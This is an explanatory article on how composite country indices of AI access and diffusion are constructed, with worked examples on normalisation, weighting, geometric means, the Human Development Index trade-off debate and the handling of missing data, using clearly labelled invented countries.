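# Measuring AI access and diffusion across countries: how indices are built and how far they can be trusted

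## What a country index of AI access or diffusion measures

Country indices of AI access and diffusion compare countries by how easily their people can obtain artificial intelligence, how many of them use it, or how well placed they are to use it later. Governments, international bodies and AI companies publish these indices, mostly as rankings. Country rankings on other subjects are much older. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that covered more than 160 indices.

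The titles of AI rankings can mislead because "readiness", "access" and "adoption" sound like near-synonyms. A country can do very well on one and badly on another.

### Readiness, access, adoption, intensity and diffusion

Readiness is the set of conditions that people expect to favour later AI use, such as skills, infrastructure and policy. Access is whether people in a country could use an AI system now if they wanted to. They can do so only if a provider offers it there, they can afford and reach it, and it works in their language. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all in a stated period. The period matters because the share who have ever used AI will always be higher than the share who used it last week. Intensity is how much, or how deeply, those people or firms use AI. Diffusion is the spread of adoption and intensity over time, between and within countries.

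Velmar, an invented country, has 10 million people aged 15 to 64. Its government has an AI strategy, its universities train many engineers and fibre cables reach most towns, so it ranks near the top of readiness indices. But data plans are expensive, and the chatbots sold there work well only in the language of the educated minority. Only 3 million people could use one if they wanted to, which makes access 30%. Last month 1.5 million did, which makes adoption 15%. Most of them are programmers who each send 60 messages a week, so intensity is high. Diffusion is slow, because there were already 1.4 million users a year ago and nearly all users still live in the capital.

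Some measures implicitly combine these quantities. Total use per head equals adoption times intensity, which for Velmar is 0.15 × 60, or 9 messages a week. A country where 60% of people send 15 messages a week each also averages 9 per head, so traffic per head alone does not distinguish the two countries.

A person has access to AI only if several conditions hold at once. Suppose that providers offer their chatbots to everyone in Velmar, that 80% of people have a usable connection, that 70% read a language the chatbots handle well and that 40% can afford the cost. The average of those four figures is 72.5%, but at most 40% of people can have access. The share could even be zero, if everyone who can afford the cost lacks either the connection or the language. Calculating the actual share requires data on all these conditions for the same people, not separate national averages.

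### Opportunity and use

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed a vocabulary for this in the late 1970s and 1980s, while arguing about what a just society should equalise. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or getting about by bicycle. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve such functionings. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, so their functioning is the same, but only the person fasting could eat.

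Access to AI is a capability in this sense, and use is a functioning. An adoption figure counts both a lawyer who dislikes chatbots and a farmer with no signal as non-users, although only the lawyer has access. Sen also distinguished owning a thing from being able to do something with it. A bicycle gives little mobility to someone who cannot ride, and a phone with a chatbot gives little to someone who cannot read the answers. So a count of devices or subscriptions measures whether people have the means to use AI, not whether they are able to use it.

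Usage data give an approximate minimum for access. Since 15% of Velmar's people used AI last month, at least 15% should have had access to it. This minimum is slightly inexact because some people get round a block or borrow a relative's account to use a service that isn't offered to them. Usage data can't show how far access exceeds the minimum, because they don't include the reasons other people didn't use AI.

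Statisticians often use data on access as a proxy for use. The OECD gives the example of a researcher who wants the number of employees who use computers, cannot get it, and instead takes the number who have access to one. It advises checking such proxies against other data where possible. With AI, it is also tempting to infer access from use, because software records use automatically but does not record how many people could use it.

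### Composites and single estimates

A user share has a unit (people per hundred) and a true value that a perfect census would find, so an estimate of it can be wrong by some amount. A composite indicator combines several separate indicators into one number per country, according to some model of the concept. A composite readiness score of 71 has no unit and no true value for a census to find, because the score exists only through the rules for making it. One can ask whether the rules are sensible and the component indicators are accurate, but there is nothing outside the index to check the score against.

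Statisticians use the word "index" for both a composite of several measures and a ratio to some base, as when a price series sets a chosen year at 100. The AI company Anthropic's AI Usage Index is a ratio. It divides a country's share of the use of Claude, the company's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 2% of that population and 1% of the use gets 0.5. Microsoft's AI User Share, an estimate of the percentage of 15-to-64-year-olds who use generative AI, is also a single quantity, but it appears in ranked tables that look like those of a composite.

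The OECD handbook quotes a 2004 summary of the long-standing dispute over composite indices. Aggregators think a single summary figure can capture something real and attract the attention of the media, and so of policy makers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good list of indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute, and treats fitness for purpose and acceptance by peers as the justification for a composite. That seems fair, though it means a popular index can become accepted faster than its accuracy improves.

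### The Human Development Index

Most later composite indices resemble the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched it in 1990, in the first Human Development Report, as a rival to national income per head. Amartya Sen, who helped design it, later recalled doubting that one crude number could capture human development. Haq wanted a crude number because that was what had made national income so influential.

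The HDI covers three dimensions: a long and healthy life, knowledge, and a decent standard of living. Four indicators feed them. Each has a fixed minimum and maximum, its goalposts, and the builder rescales the raw value to show how far the country has come from one to the other:

rescaled value = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the goalposts and work through the case of Benin, with data for 2023.

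| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| National income per head (2021 dollars, adjusted for price levels) | 100 | 75,000 | 3,806 | 0.550 |

Expected years are what a child starting school today can look forward to, and mean years are what adults aged 25 and over have had. For health the sum is (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. The education score is the plain average of the two schooling figures, 0.396. Income goes in as a natural logarithm: (ln 3,806 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.550. On an ordinary scale Benin would get about 0.05 for income. UNDP takes logarithms because an extra dollar does less to expand what people can do the more of them they already have. The last step is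 the geometric mean of the three dimensions, which since 2010 has replaced a simple average, a change that the economist Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, wants UNDP to reverse:

HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

That puts Benin in the "low" group, which covers values below 0.550. The "medium" group runs from 0.550 to 0.699, "high" runs from 0.700 to 0.799, and "very high" starts at 0.800.

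The goalposts rest partly on evidence and partly on judgement. The life expectancy scale starts at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below that. The income ceiling of $75,000 a head is more a matter of judgement, since UNDP does not want income above that level to improve a country's rank. Nine countries were already above it in 2023.

When an index sorts countries into categories, a small difference in score can change a country's category. The global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Business Standard's *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (2026) reported that India reached 0.700 in the same edition, exactly the threshold of the "high" group, with a life expectancy of 72.5 years and 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling. In *India Enters the High Human Development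 Group at 0.700*, the Indian politician Bhagatkar (2026) gives the income figure as $10,332. Applying the goalposts in the table to those four numbers gives 0.699, which is "medium". Rounding is enough to explain the gap, since 7.313 mean years of schooling instead of 7.3, a difference of less than a week per adult, would raise the result to 0.700.

The Human Development Index, the model case, reflects Sen's distinction because UNDP calls each dimension's score a proxy for capabilities. It makes the usual compromise of using income, which is a means, and years lived and years at school, which are outcomes, as evidence of what people are able to do. It also averages over everyone, which hides inequality. Business Standard reported that India's score falls from 0.700 to 0.490 when UNDP adjusts it for inequality in health, schooling and income. A national AI adoption figure hides the same kind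 of gap, for instance between Velmar's capital and its villages.

### Ten steps

OECD breaks the making of a composite into ten steps.

1. Define the concept, divide it into parts and fix the rule by which an indicator gets in (the theoretical framework).
2. Select data that are sound, relevant and available for enough countries, with proxies where the right figures do not exist.
3. Fill the missing values with estimates, a step called imputation, and record how reliable each estimate is.
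4. Examine which indicators move together and which countries resemble each other, and compare that pattern with the framework.
5. Normalise, which means putting indicators with different units on one scale.
6. Choose the weights and the formula that combines the indicators, and with them how far a good score on one may make up for a bad score on another.
7. Recompute the index under other defensible choices to see how far scores and ranks move, and which choices move them.
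8. Go back to the data and take the finished score apart, to see what drives each country's result.
9. Compare the index with other measures, simple or composite.
10. Present the results in a form that is clear and does not distort them.

Most public argument about indices is about steps 5 and 6, which include the HDI's goalposts and cube root respectively, but no later step corrects a mistake made in step 1. The OECD says composites may be very subjective in young policy fields, such as "e-business readiness", because the research behind them is still thin. AI readiness looks like a direct successor to that field. The OECD also says that builders too often mix inputs with outputs, for example by adding research spending to the number of new products and calling the total innovation. An AI index that adds data centres to users has the same problem, because a country with many data centres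 and few users could tie with one in the opposite position.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. No single test can establish it, so researchers usually gather three kinds of evidence.

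The first check on an index is whether its indicators cover all parts of the concept and nothing else. An access index without prices fails this check, whatever its statistical properties. The HDI also has gaps, and a commentary in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, lists participation, human security and environmental sustainability among them. The Technology Achievement Index, which the UN published in 2001, measures the "diffusion of recent innovations" by internet use and by the share of medium- and high-technology goods in exports. A country can assemble laptops for export even if few of its own people own one, so the second indicator reflects manufacturing more than diffusion. The OECD uses this index as its running example but warns that it is not a model of good practice.

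A measure should also agree with other measures of the same thing. If a survey and a company's usage records both measure adoption, they should rank countries in roughly the same order. Agreement is strong evidence only when the measures are independent, because two readiness indices that draw on the same broadband statistics will agree even if both are wrong.

An index should also be distinct from measures of other things, which for country indices nearly always means income. Suppose a readiness score has a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithm of income per head. Squaring that gives 0.90, so income statistically accounts for about nine tenths of the variation in scores between countries, and at most a tenth can be new information. The index may still be valid, since rich countries may really be readier, but its maker has to show that the remaining tenth is more than noise. The obvious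 test for readiness is whether high scorers later adopt AI faster than other countries with the same income. UNDP's new Nature Relationship Index, which first appeared in the 2026 report, doesn't have this problem. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on it and those with very high human development average 0.61, so it clearly measures something other than development. Whether it measures people's relationship with nature is again a question about content.

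Which of these tests applies depends on how the indicators relate to the concept. Some indicators reflect the concept, and methodologists call these reflective (or effect) indicators. For example, three surveys of AI use in Velmar with slightly different wording will all show an increase if true adoption rises. Dropping one survey makes the measure noisier, but it still measures adoption. Other indicators, called formative (or cause) indicators, make up the concept. Price, language and availability are ingredients of access, so an index without price would measure something different. The OECD's handbook mentions this issue only as one for later editions.

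The difference affects how to interpret Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that the handbook recommends for exploring data and that is high when a set of indicators moves together. A low alpha is a problem for the three surveys, but it may not be one for an access index. A country can have cheap chatbots in a language that few of its people read, and a builder who dropped the language indicator to raise alpha would no longer be measuring what keeps people from using them. Some readiness indicators look like effects of a capable state and others like things that make a state capable, so it is unclear which test an index that averages them should pass.

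When the components of an index together define what it measures, patterns in the data cannot determine how much weight each should get. UNDP gives health, education and income equal weight in the HDI because it judges them equally important, and anyone who averages price and language into an access score is making the same kind of judgement.

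## How scaling and weights decide a ranking

Two AI indices built from the same data can rank countries differently. Statisticians have to put the indicators on one scale, weight them and average them, and the method they choose at each step can change which of two countries ranks higher.

### Putting indicators on one scale

The OECD handbook lists nine methods of normalisation, including min-max, z-scores and ranks. Index builders often take logarithms before applying one of these methods.

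| Method | Score of a country with value x |
|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) |
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation |
| Rank | position of x among all the countries |
| Logarithm, then min-max | (ln x − ln minimum) / (ln maximum − ln minimum) |

Min-max scores run from 0 to 1. The minimum and maximum can come from the data or, as in the HDI, from fixed goalposts. A z-score is how many standard deviations a country is above or below the average. Ranks keep only the order, so a lead of one user counts as much as a lead of a million. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts the same as a rise from 50 to 100.

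Suppose an index gives equal weight to the share of people who use AI and to AI computing power per head, measured in arbitrary units. In Velmar, 15% of people use AI and computing power is 40 units per head. Pelland has 25% and 10 units, and Torvia leads on both measures with 35% and 50 units. Torvia then builds a data centre that raises its computing power from 50 units per head to 110, while nothing changes in the other two countries.

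| Method | Velmar before | Pelland before | Velmar after | Pelland after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| z-score | −0.34 | −0.56 | −0.63 | −0.42 |
| Rank (3 = best) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Min-max, with computing power in logarithms | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On the min-max scale, Velmar's computing score falls from (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75 to (40 − 10) / (110 − 10) = 0.30. Its adoption score is 0 both times because it has the lowest adoption of the three countries. Torvia's data centre therefore moves Velmar below Pelland. Z-scores also reverse the order. With logarithms Velmar stays ahead, because having four times Pelland's computing power still gives it a sizeable score when Torvia has eleven times. The data centre doesn't change the ranks, but ranking leaves Velmar and Pelland tied.

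Outliers like Torvia are a particular problem for AI indices because a few countries have most of the world's AI computing power. Besides taking logarithms, a builder can trim extreme values. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for example, lowers any value above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile and raises any value below the 2.5th percentile to the 2.5th. Min-max also exaggerates small differences when an indicator hardly varies. If electricity coverage ranges from 97% to 100% across countries, min-max stretches those three points over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

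Fixed goalposts stop Torvia from affecting its neighbours' scores, but those scores then depend on which goalposts the builder chooses. With both minimums at zero, a maximum of 50% for adoption and a maximum of 120 units for computing power, Velmar scores 0.317 and Pelland 0.292. If the builder raises the computing maximum to 200 to leave room for growth, Velmar scores 0.250 and Pelland 0.275, so their order reverses. In an ordinary average, one unit of an indicator is worth its weight divided by the distance between its goalposts. The higher maximum therefore cuts the value of each unit of computing power by 40%, which has the same effect on the order as lowering the weight on computing power.

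Even the unit of measurement can affect a country's score if the scaling method is badly chosen. In one of the handbook's examples, an index combines temperature and humidity after dividing each by the leading country's value. One country's score rises very slightly from one year to the next when temperatures are in Celsius but falls when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit, because the two scales put zero in different places. Min-max scaling and z-scores do not have this defect.

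### Choosing the weights

Most composites use equal weights, which assumes that a full-scale improvement in any indicator is worth as much as in any other. The result also depends on whether the equal weights apply to indicators or to groups of indicators. If an access index has four indicators of internet quality and one of price, weighting the indicators equally gives internet quality 80% of the total, while weighting the two groups equally gives it 50%. Adding a fifth internet indicator just because the data are available raises the 80% share to 83%.

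In an expert budget, each expert distributes 100 points over the indicators and the builder averages the results, which makes the judgement behind the weights explicit. The method assumes that the panel represents the people whose values should count and that the experts understand how their points will affect the index. The OECD warns that experts become inconsistent with more than ten or twelve indicators, and that they may reward urgency instead of importance, for example by giving more points to a problem they think governments have neglected. It also says that weights between broad goals, such as the economy and the environment, are a matter for ordinary voters.

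A method called "benefit of the doubt" gives every country the weights that flatter it most. For country c the score is

maximum over w of Σ w_q x_qc, subject to Σ w_q x_qk ≤ 1 for every country k, with no negative weights

where x_qc is country c's value on indicator q. The constraint means that no country may score above 1 with the weights that c has picked. Before Torvia built its data centre, Velmar would have put all its weight on computing power and scored 40/50 = 0.80. Pelland would have put all its weight on adoption and scored 25/35 = 0.71. Afterwards the best that Velmar can do is 15/35 = 0.43, so the outlier reverses this ranking as well.

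The method assumes that a country's strengths reveal its priorities. That may be reasonable where governments choose between goals, such as lowering inflation and lowering unemployment. It is much less reasonable for AI access, since a country with cheap data but no chatbot in its language has not chosen to go without the chatbot. The method is diplomatically convenient because no government can complain that other weights would have given it a higher score. But without limits on the weights, many countries tie at the top.

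The choice of weighting method can change a country's rank. The handbook weights the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index in several ways and ranks 23 countries each time. South Korea comes 5th with equal weights, 4th with expert budgets, 6th with benefit of the doubt and 2nd with paired comparisons, in which experts compare the indicators two at a time. The paired comparisons put 46% of the weight on technology exports and university enrolment. Norway is 12th with equal weights, 5th with benefit of the doubt and 16th with paired comparisons. Finland is first under every method, though it ties with the United States and Sweden under benefit of the doubt.

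### Weights from correlations: the case of DiGiX

Principal component analysis (PCA) derives the weights from the data. Its first component is the weighted sum of the standardised indicators that varies most between countries, if the squared weights must add up to 1. Indicators that are correlated with many others get large weights.

Suppose an access index has three indicators: broadband coverage, smartphone ownership and how well chatbots work in the national language. The first two have a correlation of 0.7, and the third is uncorrelated with either. The first principal component then has weights of 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and accounts for 1.7/3, or 57%, of the total variance. Language drops out of the index, even though the other two indicators don't predict how well a country does on it. Using PCA weights therefore assumes that the concept is whatever the indicators have in common, which is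 sensible for several surveys of the same adoption rate but not for the separate ingredients of access.

DiGiX, a digitisation index from the research department of the Spanish bank BBVA, uses PCA in two stages. BBVA Research's *DiGiX 2026 Update* (2026) covers 96 economies with 18 indicators in six dimensions: infrastructure, costs, users' adoption, firms' adoption, government adoption and regulation. BBVA Research standardises the indicators, reverses the sign of prices and cybercrime, and takes the first principal component within each dimension. It then runs a second PCA on the six results to produce the final score. The United States ranks first, followed by Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

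BBVA Research argues that this avoids arbitrary weights. It removes one kind of discretion, but the builders still choose the indicators and how to group them, and those choices determine the correlations. Government adoption has only one indicator, a United Nations measure of online participation, so that indicator carries the weight of a whole dimension. Anthropic's AI Usage Index shares the weight of the firms' dimension with software commits, app downloads and domain registrations.

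The final component accounts for 72.4% of the variance of the six dimensions, and all six contribute fairly evenly to it. Even contributions mean that the dimensions are about equally correlated with one another. If the correlations between six standardised dimensions were all 0.67, PCA would give the dimensions equal weights automatically, and the first component would account for almost exactly 72.4% of the variance. The even contributions therefore do not confirm that digitisation cannot be reduced to a single factor, as BBVA Research takes them to. A single component with nearly three quarters of the variance is closer to evidence for one dominant factor. Income is the obvious candidate, since the logarithm of GDP per head accounts for about 78% of the variation in DiGiX scores. BBVA Research also suggests that a high share validates the choice of indicators, but it does not, because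 car ownership would probably fit the component well too.

PCA weights change whenever the data or the list of countries changes, so a country's score can change between editions even if nothing in the country has changed. The ranking's AI figures come from one week of Claude use in August 2025, and Anthropic reported no values for China, Hong Kong or Russia for that week. BBVA Research estimated those three from other AI diffusion data, scaled to Denmark, so its placement of Hong Kong among the world leaders in AI adoption relies on an estimate.

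### A weight is not an influence

Readers usually take a weight of 25% to mean that an indicator decides a quarter of the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show why it usually doesn't. They measure the influence of indicator x_i on an index y by the share of the variance of y that would disappear, on average, if x_i were the same everywhere:

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y)

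When the relation between the two is a straight line, this is simply their squared correlation.

In the paper's example, a university dean averages scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. Suppose the scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance of the average, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the last two, but its own formula gives 1/9.) For any given weights, an indicator has more influence when its scores vary more. Similarly, if nearly every government has published an AI strategy, a "strategy" indicator with 20% of the weight in an AI index hardly affects the ranking.

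The dean could standardise the scores to a variance of 1. But if teaching and administration now have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to both, the squared correlations with the average are 0.66 for both teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. A professor might reasonably complain that teaching counts about three times as much as research, even though the formula weights them equally. Correlated indicators reinforce each other, as internet use, broadband and smartphones do in most digital indices.

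In well-known composites, an indicator's weight can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. In the 2009 HDI, school enrolment had a weight of 1/9 and income a weight of 1/3, but Paruolo and colleagues find that their influences were 0.81 and 0.84 across 142 countries. (Influences can add up to more than 1 when indicators are correlated.) All four indicators ranked countries similarly, so the weights made little difference. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave the same weight to two of its five parts, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", but one had an influence of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth, because some parts of the index were negatively correlated.

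Changing the weights does not always help. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would produce the declared influence in five of these indices. In four of them, some weights would have to be negative, so a country would lose points by improving on those components.

This evidence undermines any claim that an indicator "makes up 20% of the ranking". It does not prove that the weights are wrong, because a weight can also express how much an improvement is worth. Clean water, for example, matters just as much in a group of countries that all have it, although it cannot affect their order. The OECD makes the related point that weights in ordinary and geometric averages express trade-offs, not importance. Index builders who intend their weights as trade-offs should say so and defend them on that basis, but very few do.

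### Arithmetic and geometric means

An arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. A geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, so a very high score on one indicator compensates much less for low scores on the others. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives the uneven country more incentive to raise a low score. If each country gains one point on its second indicator, the geometric mean rises by 19% for the uneven country and 4% for the balanced one.

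How much less a strong component can buy back depends on how weak the other one is. Take a country that scores 0.4 on each of two components, and suppose that the second falls. This is what the first must rise to if the index is to stay at 0.4:

| Second component falls to | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.60 (impossible) |
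| 0 | 0.80 | no value is enough |

The arithmetic and geometric means give similar results for small losses in a component but very different ones when a component is near zero. If any component is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other scores are. In Anand's example, a country has component scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. If the first rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at 0. Builders often replace the zero with a small number. In its Gender Inequality Index, for example, UNDP counts a parliament without women as having 0.1% women. Anand asks why UNDP doesn't use 0.01%. The choice matters because, in a geometric mean of three components, each tenfold cut in the replacement value divides the result by 2.15.

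Goalposts also work differently in a geometric mean. The distance between them is a common factor for all countries, so moving a maximum cannot change the ranking unless some countries reach it. Moving a minimum can change the ranking drastically, because a country just above the minimum scores close to zero on that indicator.

A geometric mean gives a country a score of zero if any component is zero. This is sometimes right for access to AI, because a low price doesn't help if no provider offers a chatbot in the country. It is harder to justify for readiness, since a country with good engineers but no written AI strategy is still partly ready. Even for access, a geometric mean can be too lenient. Velmar's four conditions stood at 100%, 80%, 70% and 40%, which gives a geometric mean of 69%, but at most 40% of its people can have access because access requires all four.

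Some methods almost eliminate compensation. A Condorcet ranking compares countries in pairs, and the country ahead on indicators that carry more of the weight wins, regardless of the size of its leads. The pairwise results can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* applies this method to the whole HDI and compares the result with the official 2020 ranking.

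### The price of a year of life in the HDI

In 2010, UNDP switched the HDI from an arithmetic to a geometric mean to end "perfect substitutability", under which a rise in one component's score could always offset an equal fall in another's. That year it also changed the education indicators, replaced GDP with gross national income, and set new goalposts of 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy and $163 and $108,211 for income per head.

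In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2010) objected that few users would notice what this had done to the value the HDI places on a long life in poor countries. His argument uses the implied trade-off, which here is the extra income per head (Y) needed to keep the HDI constant when life expectancy (L) falls by one year. It equals the gain in the HDI from one more year of life expectancy divided by the gain from one more dollar of income.

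With the arithmetic mean, a year adds 1 / [3(L_max − L_min)] to the index and a dollar adds 1 / [3Y(ln Y_max − ln Y_min)]. Dividing the first by the second gives

value of a year = Y × (ln Y_max − ln Y_min) / (L_max − L_min)

With the geometric mean, a year adds HDI / [3(L − L_min)] and a dollar adds HDI / [3Y(ln Y − ln Y_min)], so that

value of a year = Y × (ln Y − ln Y_min) / (L − L_min)

With the 2010 goalposts, the arithmetic mean makes an extra year of life expectancy worth 10.3% of income in every country. With the geometric mean, the percentage depends on how far the country is above the minimums for income and life expectancy. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 a head, barely above the minimum of $163, and a life expectancy of about 47 years. An extra year there is worth $18 under the arithmetic mean and about 50 cents under the geometric mean.

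Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated the value the index places on an extra year of life expectancy in every country, and got $0.51 for Zimbabwe, $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. If a policy raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year, the country's index score would rise. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries. With the same goalposts, the new value equals the old one multiplied by the income score and divided by the life expectancy score, so it falls wherever a country scores better on life expectancy than on income, as most do. Ravallion also found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

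The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi used Ravallion's paper to argue that the new formula made Africa look worse. Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the report, replied that the HDI measures capabilities, not welfare, so its trade-offs are not the prices that anyone puts on life. In his view, the value of an extra year of life differs 17,000-fold between the richest and poorest countries because income does a great deal for people's opportunities when they lack food and shelter, and almost nothing once they are rich. He also defended imperfect substitution with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic, which should surely care more about health afterwards than before. Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula, and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

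Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that Rodríguez could not dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant while criticising the old index for having constant ones. A trade-off is the ratio of two marginal weights, so choosing a formula also means choosing trade-offs. He added that the diminishing weight on income was only part of the explanation, because the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries.

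The arithmetic supports him on that last point. The richest country had 460 times the income of the poorest, so the logarithm, which was already in the old index, explains a 460-fold gap in the value of a year, and the geometric mean explains the remaining factor of about 37. In Zimbabwe, an extra year of life added about a third as much to the 2010 index as it would have with an arithmetic mean and the same goalposts, while an extra dollar added about twelve times as much. Rodríguez's example of an epidemic is also awkward, because although the new formula raises the value of a year when life expectancy falls, a year was worth 51 cents in Zimbabwe, which had had one of the world's worst HIV epidemics.

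Rodríguez is right that UNDP did not set a price on anyone's life. But even as a measure of capabilities alone, the formula implies that an extra 52 cents a year does more for a Zimbabwean's opportunities than another year of life expectancy, which is very hard to believe. Rodríguez's figure for Africa shows that the regional average changed little, which is compatible with Ravallion's reply that countries with low scores had sizeable downward revisions.

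Much of the extreme result comes from the minimum income, which UNDP had set at the lowest income in its data, Zimbabwe's own in 2008. With UNDP's current minimum of $100, the same Zimbabwean figures give $3.69 instead of 50 cents. For Benin in 2023, with income of $3,806 a head and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, the current formula values an extra year of life at about $340, or 9% of income, compared with $388 under an arithmetic mean. The objection still applies, but for most countries it is now much weaker than the 51-cent figure suggests.

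Anand objects to the geometric mean for a different reason. An extra year of life added the same amount to the HDI everywhere under the old formula, but under the new one it adds less where people are poorer or have less schooling. He thinks this contradicts the principle that everyone has an equal claim to life. He cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe, last in 2010, would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next country through health alone. The old index can also be split neatly into the contributions of its components, unlike the new one. He recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, with goalposts of 40 and 90 years for life expectancy.

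His points about zeros and near-zeros are the strongest argument against the geometric mean. The argument from equal claims is weaker than it looks, because it holds only in index points. In dollars, the arithmetic mean still values a year of life at $18 in Zimbabwe and at thousands in the richest countries, because the index uses the logarithm of income. Anand's narrower life expectancy range would raise the value of a year to 13% of income in every country, so its dollar value would still depend on how rich the country is.

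Ravallion preferred to keep imperfect substitution and drop the geometric mean. The economist Satya Chakravarty had proposed an index in 2003 that raises each component's score to a power r between 0 and 1 before averaging:

(I_life^r + I_schooling^r + I_income^r) / 3

With r = 1 this is an arithmetic mean. With a smaller r, gains count for more in components where a country is weak, but a zero in one component doesn't reduce the whole index to zero. If r is 0.5 and income enters without a logarithm, the 2010 goalposts make a year of life in Zimbabwe worth about $29. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for dropping the logarithm, which is a real gap in the proposal.

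In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Eduardo Zambrano (2017) found that Chakravarty's indices have clearly more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. He calls this a paradox, traces it to particular axioms behind each formula, and shows how to build an index without those axioms, with the public helping to decide the trade-offs.

A formula can produce a sensible ranking but poor trade-offs, because a ranking depends on how far apart countries are now, while a trade-off describes what happens when one of them changes slightly. Judging a ranking sensible also requires a prior view of which countries are more developed. People have such views about Norway and Niger, but far weaker ones about which of two countries has better access to AI. A plausible ranking is therefore poor evidence for an AI index, and its builder has more reason to calculate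 the trade-offs and publish them.

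## Testing an index against missing data, errors and other choices

A change of scale, weights or formula can reverse the order of two countries, so a careful builder recomputes an index under many defensible methods before publishing it. The builder first has to decide how to treat countries with missing figures. Missing figures are common in AI statistics because many countries have never run a survey of AI use.

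### Why figures are missing

Figures are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the missing figures or to anything else about the countries, as might happen if a flood damaged an archive. Figures are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on things the statistician has data on. For example, poor countries may run fewer AI surveys than rich ones, but among countries with the same income, those without a survey may have the same average adoption as those with one. Figures are not missing at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing figure itself, even among otherwise similar countries. This could happen if governments are less likely to pay for a survey of AI use when they think few people use it.

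Most gaps in country data are probably of this last kind. A weak state or small market tends to lower a figure and makes it less likely that anyone collects it. Governments also sometimes hold back figures that embarrass them. Company data have similar gaps. Anthropic reports no Claude use for China, where it does not offer the service, so the missing figure is almost certainly low.

The data behind the UN's 2001 Technology Achievement Index, reprinted in the OECD handbook, show how closely missing data can track a country's level of development. Of the 72 countries ranked, the top 23 have figures for all eight indicators, while each of the bottom 25 lacks at least one. These gaps are clearly not completely random. No statistical test can show whether they depend on the missing figures themselves, because the test would need those figures.

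### Filling the gaps

Ostrin, another invented country, has never surveyed AI use. Suppose an index averages two scores, the share of people with a usable internet connection divided by 100% and the share who use AI divided by a goalpost of 50%. Torvia has 90% connected and 35% using AI, Pelland has 85% and 25%, and Velmar has 80% and 15%. They score 0.80, 0.68 and 0.55. Ostrin has 74% connected, and its rank depends on how the index's builder handles the missing figure for AI use.

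| Treatment of the gap | Implied AI use in Ostrin | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter zero | 0% | 0.37 | 4 |
| Predict from connection by regression | 3% | 0.40 | 4 |
| Copy the most similar country (Velmar) | 15% | 0.52 | 4 |
| Enter the mean of the other countries | 25% | 0.62 | 3 |
| Leave blank and use the other score | 37% | 0.74 | 2 |

Leaving the gap blank in effect gives Ostrin a higher score for AI use than any other country, because averaging only the available scores has the same effect as filling each gap with the average of that country's other scores. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, leaves gaps blank in its Global Innovation Index for transparency. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, call this practice "shadow" imputation and warn that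 it can bias a country's rank up or down.

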